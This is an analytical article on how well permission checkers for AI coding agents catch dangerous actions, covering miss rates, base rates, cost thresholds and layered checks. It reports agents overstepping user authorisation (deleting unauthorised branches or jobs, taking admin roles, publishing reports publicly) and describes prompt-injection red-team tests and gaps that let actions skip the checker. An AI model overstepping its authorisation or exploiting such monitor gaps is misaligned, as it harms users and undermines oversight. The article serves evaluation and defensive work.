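A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means 9 misses, so *p* = 9/52 = 0.173. The formula gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. The data therefore fit a checker that misses one overeager action in eleven and also one that misses almost one in three. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses in 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The range in the table covers both 3 and 4 misses.)

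Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side of 17% would take about 217 cases. Showing that a miss rate is very low takes more. If a checker misses none of *n* cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, so a developer needs around 300 dangerous cases without a miss to claim a rate below 1%.

These calculations treat the cases as unrelated. But cases from the same session or scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Beno accounted for this by resampling whole families of scenarios. Interruptions for Jev 1.14 fell by 25.8 percentage points, with an interval from 13 to 41. Treating the 252 actions as unrelated would have given an interval less than half as wide.

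Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in how the testers chose or used the cases. Anthropic tuned the first stage for a low miss rate on the same set of overeager actions that it used to report that rate, so the first stage will probably miss a larger share of new ones. Anthropic also doesn't say that anyone individually labelled the 10,000 calls used to measure false alarms. If some of the roughly 40 calls that the full pipeline blocked were dangerous, the true false-alarm rate is lower than 0.4%.

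The gap between 17% and 5.7% is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent. Sometimes the checker took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. When an agent leaks passwords to an unknown address, the user has seldom said anything that resembles permission. Testing another 10,000 synthetic leaks would therefore give a very precise miss rate for leaks but almost no information about how well the checker judges consent.

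### What happens when dangerous actions are rare

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe the checker. How many of its blocks are correct also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If π is the share of actions that are dangerous, then

share of blocks that are correct = π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate].

Anthropic hasn't published π for its users. The table below applies the full pipeline's rates, an 83% catch rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, to several assumed values:

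| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the checker stops about 8 of them, lets about 2 run, and blocks about 40 harmless actions. The first stage alone would stop about 9 but block about 850 harmless actions. A user who finds that most blocks are mistaken therefore can't conclude that the checker is bad, because the agent may just rarely do anything dangerous.

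Most published tests contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than a real agent would produce. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's record after the fact. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also tested its own detector, which ranked a hijacked session above a normal one 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

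The share of correct alerts also depended on the harmless sessions in the test. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as Abbasi and colleagues changed the proportion of those sessions that resembled attacks, while the detector and attack rate stayed the same. A developer therefore can't work out this share from someone else's test set, even after adjusting for how rare attacks are.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop. In a test where 87% of the agent's runs had failed, at least 97% of a detector's flags were correct. The expected figure would be 25% at a failure rate of 5%, and 6% at a failure rate of 1%. The paper recommends setting the detector's threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. This is sensible when people have to read every alert, but a developer can accept a much lower share of correct blocks when a false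 alarm only makes the agent try another approach.

### When the test's wording gives away the answer

If most misses come from misjudging consent, a useful test has to make consent as hard to judge as it is in practice. While building a test called OVEREAGER-BENCH, Qu and colleagues found that wording can easily remove this difficulty. The test contains 500 scenarios in which a user asks for something harmless and the agent might do too much. In one, the user wants the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production passwords. The researchers tested four agent products with six underlying models, in about 7,500 runs.

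In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether a block of text stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. They conclude that an agent given the statement compares its actions with the text instead of having to infer the limits.

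The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers chose the pilot scenarios by hand. In the 500-scenario set, where they varied several other features at once, the rate for GLM-4.6 was 11.8% with explicit limits and 14.4% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot results were also unstable. With another random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of the scenarios without the statement, compared with 21.1% in the first run.

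The researchers had switched off the permission checks, so these rates describe the agents and not any checker. Still, a test of a checker could go wrong in the same way. If the user in a test case writes "delete my local branches but leave the server alone", the checker only has to compare the command with that sentence, but real users write requests like "clean up old branches", which don't state any limits. A developer should take the wording of test requests from real sessions where possible, and report results separately for requests that state their limits and requests that don't.

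### Setting the threshold from the costs

Any checker can miss less if it blocks more, so the developer has to decide how many false alarms one miss is worth. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and suppose the checker estimates that an action is dangerous with probability *p*. Allowing the action costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is at least as good when *pM* ≥ (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

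*p* ≥ *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If blocking a safe action and missing a harmful one are equally bad, the checker should block an action when the probability that it is harmful is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%.

Telling the checker how serious each kind of mistake is, so that it can weigh them, can also change its estimate of how likely a failure is. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 proposed code changes, half of which had failed their tests. Four AI reviewers estimated the probability that each change would fail and decided whether to accept it. When the instructions said that accepting a bad change was ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, the estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the code and the evidence were the same. Some of this was ordinary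 variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the shift was clearly larger than that variation.

The reviewers' decisions were also poor. Rejecting every change would have produced a loss of 1 unit per pair of changes, while their own decisions produced losses between 1.4 and 3.7. Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the model only for the probability and weighing the possible losses in ordinary code. That avoided the excess losses, but at ten to one the resulting system accepted nothing, because its estimates weren't accurate enough to identify any change as safe at that threshold. Half the changes were bad by design, so this is weak evidence of how often such a system would approve changes in normal use. It does show that blocking everything is the best policy when even the safest-looking action has a probability of danger above the threshold.

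The same reasoning works for a checker that answers only yes or no. Here are four policies for 10,000 actions, again assuming that 10 are dangerous and using Anthropic's March rates:

| Policy | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Allow everything | 10 | 0 | less than about 5 false alarms |
| Full pipeline | 1.7 | 40 | about 5 to 800 false alarms |
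| First stage alone | 0.7 | 849 | about 800 to 14,000 false alarms |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,990 | more than about 14,000 false alarms |

Each boundary is the number of false alarms a change adds divided by the number of misses it prevents. For example, going from the full pipeline to the first stage alone adds about 809 false alarms and prevents about 1.04 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The miss rates come from 52 actions, so these boundaries could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Each false alarm may also do more harm as false alarms become more frequent, because frustrated users may turn the check off, as Jing and colleagues warn.

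Always blocking the agent can be right for one kind of action, even though it sounds absurd for a whole coding session. Suppose that 1 in 20 of an agent's attempts to delete something from a production database is unauthorised, and that the checker's error rates are the same for these attempts as for other actions. Blocking every attempt is then the least harmful policy if a miss is more than about 260 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, 260 of them take a little over four hours, and losing a production database would usually do far more harm than that. A fixed rule that always blocks these deletions and leaves them to a person is therefore better than this checker.

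## What tests of deployed checkers have found

The calculations above use error rates that Anthropic measured on its own checker in March 2026. Miss rates in other tests from the same year ranged from 0% to 81%. These tests used different checkers, test cases and counting methods. The differences in test cases and counting methods alone can change a miss rate by tens of percentage points.

### When a request could cover too much

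In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich published what they call the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. In each case, the agent could reach some targets that the user had authorised and others, often with similar names, that the user had not.

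For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers a job named `job-dev-4812-a` but not its neighbour `job-dev-4812-s`. The researchers varied each kind of request in three ways:

- Wording, in four steps from naming the job outright to remarking that it "could use attention".
- Breadth, in four steps from a single named target to a whole range of tickets.
- Stakes, with one version for a development system and one for a production system.

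That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 requests for each kind of work. Under a fixed policy, an action was authorised only if everything it touched matched the ticket, owner and system in the request. This policy determined the right answers, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a particular deletion was reasonable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the agent, in isolated environments with simulated command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something:

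| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checker blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Checker allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never reached the checker | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 115 went ahead, which is an end-to-end miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 74–87%). The 93 actions that never reached the checker, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through by design. Among the 160 actions that the checker did judge, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). In terms of coverage and catch rate,

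end-to-end miss rate = 1 − (91/142 × 27/91) = 1 − (0.641 × 0.297) = 0.81.

In this test, the checker's mistakes raised the miss rate more than the unchecked edits did, although Ji and colleagues call the unchecked edits their most consequential finding. A flawless checker with the same coverage would have missed 51 of the 142 actions, or 36%. Sending every action to the existing checker would have left the miss rate at about 70%, assuming it judged file edits as well as it did commands.

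The unchecked edits are also partly a result of how the researchers built the environment. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the simulated system's record file, and the test counted that as a cancellation or deletion. On a real cluster, editing a text file wouldn't normally cancel anything. But some teams keep the configuration of live servers in ordinary project files, and an edit to one of these can take effect as soon as another program reads it. Restoring the file with version control wouldn't undo what that program did. The gap seems to have persisted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used a version of Claude Code from later in the year, reports that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the checker.

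Branch deletion tests the checker most directly, because the agent used only Git commands and all of them reached the checker. It blocked 5 of 22 unauthorised actions and 2 of 10 authorised ones. According to Ji and colleagues, it rarely blocked the agent from deleting one particular branch belonging to a colleague, but was more likely to block a command that deleted several branches from the server at once. They suggest that it reacts to how broad a command looks instead of verifying each target. This is plausible, since the checker can't see the results of earlier commands, such as a list of branches and their owners.

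But the evidence for that explanation is thin. The miss rate fell from 94.4% for requests with one named target to 77.6% for the broadest requests, but the mix of tasks also changed, and the pattern was weaker within each kind of task. The two confidence intervals, 83% to 100% and 66% to 89%, overlap, although the paper says they don't.

The checker was stricter when the stakes were higher. It had a lower miss rate on production systems than on development systems (74.7% against 88.1%) but a much higher false alarm rate (34.8% against 9.2%). Clearer wording from the user did not consistently lower the miss rate, which was 80.8% for explicit commands, 72.7% for wording of intermediate clarity, and 87.8% for hints.

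The researchers also ran all the requests with the checks switched off, to measure how much the checker helped. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without the checker and 42 with it. A gain of four tasks could easily be chance, because the researchers ran each request only once in each mode. Safe completions rose only for restarting services, from 14 to 19 out of 32. They didn't change for branches and jobs, and they fell from 7 to 6 for deleting stored files. Safe completion is a demanding standard for judging a checker, because blocking a bad action doesn't count unless the agent then finds a good one.

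Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions by comparing each with the policy. A person relabelled 50 of them and agreed with the model on 44. The paper reports that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the end-to-end miss rate only to 79.6%, but this assumes the other 203 labels are correct. At the same rate of disagreement, a person would dispute about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that the model had wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

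### How 81% and 17% can both be right

In March Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% for the same product. The confidence interval for that figure extends only up to 30%, so chance doesn't explain the difference between it and the result from Ji and colleagues. Ji and colleagues say the two results don't contradict each other and attribute the difference to workload. They describe the 17% as a figure for production traffic. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) more precisely describes its source as "a curated set of 52 overeager actions".

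Part of the gap arises because the 81% includes actions the checker never saw, whereas Anthropic's figure covers only cases the checker judged. The 70.3% is therefore the fairer number to compare with Anthropic's.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's set contained only actions that someone had already found objectionable. Ji and colleagues deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones and counted any action that touched a forbidden target, however minor the harm. Their harmless cases were also harder. Most real tool calls are well within what the user has authorised, which helps to explain why the checker's false-alarm rate was 0.4% on Anthropic's traffic and 31.9% in Ji and colleagues' test.

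A team's own miss rate would then depend on how many of its agents' dangerous actions resemble each set. Suppose that one in ten resembles the Ji cases and the rest resemble Anthropic's. The checker would miss

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 70.3% ≈ 22%

of the dangerous actions it judged. With an even split it would miss about 44%. A team whose agents manage shared clusters full of similarly named jobs should expect to be nearer the higher figure than a team whose agents write self-contained programs. Both sets of results describe the checker as it was in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has since given it more rules and more facts about the project.

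### Recognising an operation without judging consent

OpenAI's published catch rate for overeager actions is much higher. Trębacz and colleagues at the company report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager requests, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the rate is. It could be 28 out of 31, with a confidence interval from 75% to 97%, or 903 out of 1,000, with an interval from 88% to 92%.

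The evaluation also includes no false-alarm rate for harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. The false alarms it does measure come from ordinary internal work, which is easier to judge. A reviewer that denied every request mentioning deletion might do well on both measures and still be useless to someone whose job requires deleting things. The reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test in the same evaluation, but that score is counted by whole trajectories, which is the looser method.

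Some of the highest catch rates come from tests by Beno, whose employer was preparing to sell the kind of check involved. He tested 22 commercial decision models from 15 vendors and two general-purpose models. A decision model takes a description and a list of questions and returns a probability for each answer. It is fast and cheap because it doesn't write any text. One of the leading models, Jev 1.14, typically answered in 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests.

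Each question asked whether an action broke a particular rule, such as the rule against permanently deleting data. When the rules were one-sentence definitions, the eight leading models caught 85–90% of the violations. Adding examples and counterexamples raised the catch rate of every model that was still available, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. Seven models then caught 98.1–98.6% of the violations, and the weakest caught 69.9%. An action can break several rules at once, so a model may miss one violation and still flag the action. Those seven models failed to flag only 0.5–1.3% of the dangerous actions.

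There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. First, the models that wrote the examples had read the same rulebook as the models that labelled the cases, so some of the improvement came from telling the checker what the labellers counted as a violation. This is a legitimate way to build a product, but the catch rate then measures agreement with the rulebook, and a user might define violations differently. Second, performance was lower on scenarios that Beno added after the first studies. Jev 1.14 caught 98.2% of violations in the main test and 95.6% in the new one.

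The larger limitation is that the models never saw the user's request in the main results. They had to recognise what an action does, and they were instructed that the user's permission doesn't change this. In the session with the old branches, such a model should flag the deletion from the shared server whether the user wrote "clean up old branches" or named every branch, and the default policy would then block it. These tests therefore leave out misjudged consent, the main cause of the misses that Anthropic examined.

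This also helps explain why longer rules helped nearly every model that Beno tested, while Anthropic found no rewording of its checker's instructions that was better overall. Rules can list the commands that delete a branch, but not everything a user might say that falls just short of permission. A cheap decision model may therefore be good at picking out the actions that deserve attention, leaving a stronger model or the user to decide whether the user allowed them. Beno leaves open how much it would help to show the decision model the user's request.

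Developers who use these models should also repeat their tests periodically. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the catch rates of two models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points, although the model names stayed the same.

### Deliberate attacks

Prompt injection differs from overeagerness because the instructions come from someone who wants to cause harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside address. They note in a footnote that the rate was 90.2% across all attack categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering.

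The explanation in the footnote is that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some cases were mislabeled, and the usual remedy is to correct the labels and recalculate the rate for all categories. Leaving whole categories out of the headline figure also excludes any serious deletions that the reviewer did miss, so the 90.2% is the more relevant figure for someone worried mainly about deleted data. In OpenAI's own attack tests, an attacker could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and the company does not present Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

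Anthropic has published results from two outside groups it worked with. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

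Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the unseen attacks with the ones it had used to make the improvements. It doesn't publish the rate for the unseen attacks alone. If the old checker had missed 12% of those as well, the new rate would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

The two figures are close, so there is little sign that Anthropic patched only the attacks it was shown. False-alarm rates for both versions would make the result more useful by showing whether the checker had simply become stricter.

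Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. It describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But more malicious actions aren't always harder to catch. In March, the checker missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks.

The other outside group, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July 2026. It prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts on each model. A successful attack would have led to serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The results, with counts worked out from the published percentages, were:

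| Agent | Checks off | Checker on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

Zero successes in 720 attempts on a model, made up of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, could still be consistent with a success rate above 1%. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 3/720, or 0.4%. But an attack that fails once in a scenario will probably fail again in the same scenario. Counting each scenario only once gives an upper limit of about 3/72, or 4%. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the repeated runs varied, and 4% is the more cautious choice.

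Even a true rate of zero would reveal little about the checker, because the Claude models hardly ever fell for these attacks without it. At most, auto mode reduced the number of successful attacks from two to zero. If it had no effect, each success was equally likely to occur with the checks on or off, so there was a one in four chance that both would occur with them off. Any reduction might also have come from auto mode's separate scan of incoming text. Testing the checker properly would require an agent that is often hijacked, or a set of hijacked actions fed directly to the checker.

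The Codex results come closer to such a test, since the same model was much more vulnerable there. Successful attacks fell by 69% with Auto-review on, compared with Full Access mode. But Full Access mode also removes the sandbox, so the reduction is the combined effect of the sandbox and the reviewer.

The comparison between the companies is weaker than it appears from the table. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, so Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying models more than the full set of protections. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't tested, and not against either company's checker. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and sells one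 of the two products.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the results on his blog, accepts that the checker is better than asking people to approve every action, which Anthropic had tested on 1,053 paid testers. He is less convinced that it stops prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation, particularly for attacks that arrive through malicious outside software. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from an attack whether or not a checker recognised it.

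### Evidence from real use

Synthetic cases can't show how often a checker fails in ordinary work, and the published figures from real use don't show it directly. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. The requests came from OpenAI's internal use in March 2026, and users had approved all of them. If the users were always right, Auto-review's false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

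But OpenAI built the reviewer partly because users approve commands they don't understand. Suppose that users had carelessly approved 50 dangerous requests in a sample of 10,000. A perfect reviewer would agree with them 99.5% of the time, and a reviewer that approved everything would agree 100%. The approval rate is good evidence that Auto-review seldom gets in the way, but it provides almost no information about how many dangerous requests Auto-review misses. OpenAI's other usability figure, an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, is even less informative about the reviewer because it counts every action that stayed inside the sandbox as approved.

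Anthropic has tried to measure harm directly, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded them on Anthropic's 0–10 scales for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (a severity of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic examined.

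These are shares of flagged sessions, however, and a user wants to know the risk across all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and that the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At these rates, serious harm would occur in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the worse record. If the safety systems flagged both modes equally often, serious harm would be less than half as common in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the safety systems flagged each mode.

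The users may also have differed, since auto mode was still optional in May and June and the people who switched it on might have had more experience or less risky work. Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. Any harm in an auto mode session has already got past one model, and a similar model might overlook it for the same reason, whereas no model has screened the harm that a tired user approved. Having people grade a few hundred of the sessions, without telling them the mode, would show how large this effect is.

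A high number of denials is weak evidence that a checker prevents harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contained at least one denial, and cites this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a harmless session with 26 tool calls would have a 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone would have to look at the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

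Anthropic examined some of its own cases and describes three in which the checker blocked an agent's action. In one session, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the checker has stopped serious actions in real work, but three successes chosen by the developer can't show how many similar actions got through.

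### What each figure counts

The 0% and the 81% at the two ends of the range don't measure the same thing, and neither do most of the figures between them:

| Result | Published by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 81.0% missed | Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised actions in maintenance tasks with similar-looking targets, including actions the checker never saw |
| 70.3% missed, 31.9% false alarms | Ji and colleagues | The same tasks, counting only actions that reached the checker |
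| 90.3% caught | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager requests to leave the sandbox |
| Up to 98.6% caught | Beno | Rule violations in synthetic actions, judged without the user's request |
| 99.3% caught, or 90.2% with all categories | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injection cases |
| 7% missed, down from 12% | Anthropic | Apollo's synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had used to improve the checker |
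| 0 successes in 720 attempts per model | Anthropic | Prompt injection against the agent, the scan of incoming text and the checker together |
| 99.1% approved | Trębacz and colleagues | Agreement with users who had approved the same real requests |
| 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, 6.3% under manual approval | Anthropic | Serious unrequested harm among sessions already flagged for review, as graded by a model |

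## Calculating how much a second check adds

Every checker in these tests probably misses some dangerous actions, so a developer might add a second check after the first, such as another model, a fixed program or a person. A dangerous action then runs only if both checks miss it.

The miss rates of two checks multiply only if the checks miss independently, which is a strict condition. Learning that the first check missed a dangerous action must not change the probability that the second will miss it too. If this holds, two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, and three independent checks would miss 0.1%. A developer could then make the miss rate as low as they wanted by adding more mediocre checks.

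### When some actions are hard for every check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of dangerous actions are easy to recognise, such as sending a file of passwords to an unknown address. The other 10% are hard, such as deleting a team's branches after the user asked to "clean up old branches". A typical check misses 2% of the easy actions and 90% of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is

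0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 10.8%.

Now add a second check that is just as good and works entirely separately. Both checks miss an easy action with probability 0.02², or 0.04%, and a hard one with probability 0.90², or 81%. Together they miss

0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 8.1%.

Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted 1.2%. With more checks, the prediction gets even worse:

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if misses were independent | Missed by all, in this example |
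|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 7.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 3.5% |

The first check catches most of the easy actions, so an action it misses has an 83% chance (0.09/0.108) of being hard. The second check catches 89% of dangerous actions overall but only 25% of those the first one missed.

The general formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying a way of making software more reliable, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The same mathematics applies to checks. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen check misses a particular dangerous action. Two separately chosen checks both miss that action with probability θ², so over all dangerous actions they both miss the average of θ². The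 variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the square of the average is 0.0117 and the variance is 0.0697, which add up to 0.0814. A variance can't be negative, so checks of this kind never do better on average than independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every dangerous action is equally hard to recognise, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

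A low miss rate doesn't make two checks independent, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies from one action to another. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. The difference is small because the two conditions are alike. At the other extreme, a check that always gives the same verdict on the same action misses each action either always or never, so running it twice adds nothing.

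Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs an engineer would need to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, in a hypothetical case where the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but it would take seventeen with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

### When different checks find different actions hard

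The calculation so far assumes that every check finds the same actions hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. If checks A and B are of different kinds, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same actions and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Suppose that A misses 90% of one tenth of the dangerous actions, B misses 90% of a different tenth, and each misses 2% of everything else. Each still misses 10.8% overall. But together they miss only

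0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.4%,

which is better than independence would give. So two checks with individual miss rates of 10.8% could jointly miss 0.4% or 8.1%, and their separate scores can't show which.

A developer shouldn't count on the lower figure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that nobody could at the time justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Language models share many errors, even across developers, and recent measurements on pairs of AI systems also show shared errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), for example, two agents that sorted cases by urgency were both wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

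Littlewood and colleagues also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. If the second method is much less reliable than the first, a mixed pair can fail more often than two programs written using the first. Improving the second check can also make both checks fail together more often, if the improvement makes it more like the first. *SpecLook* (2026) tested pairs of models on questions about images. Giving the second model a view shared with the first cut its error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%, but the rate at which both models were wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points. A developer who shows two checkers the same record of a session could face this trade-off.

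### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

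Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases.

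Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second possibility. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times because of it, and the first failed every time the second did. Neither studying at different universities nor having more experience prevented shared failures. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other programs shared.

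These were short programs, mostly by people with less than a year of work experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the result would hold for every application. Redundancy can still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

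Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures involved parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is a threefold improvement, whereas a hundredfold or more would be expected if programs this reliable failed independently.

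The finding about ambiguity matters most for checking agents. Two checkers given the instruction "clean up old branches" work from the same ambiguous specification, even if different companies made them.

### A person and a model judging the same commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 professional testers allows this calculation for a person and a model. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

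People blocked 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that people had approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and auto mode had missed commands independently, both would have missed about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110. The difference is clearer in the detection rates, since people caught only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The model of varying difficulty predicts this, because a command that gets past the checker is probably also harder for a person to recognise as dangerous.

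If either check could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the person to auto mode raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while adding auto mode to the person raises it from 13.6% to 89.6%. How much a second check adds therefore depends heavily on which check was already there.

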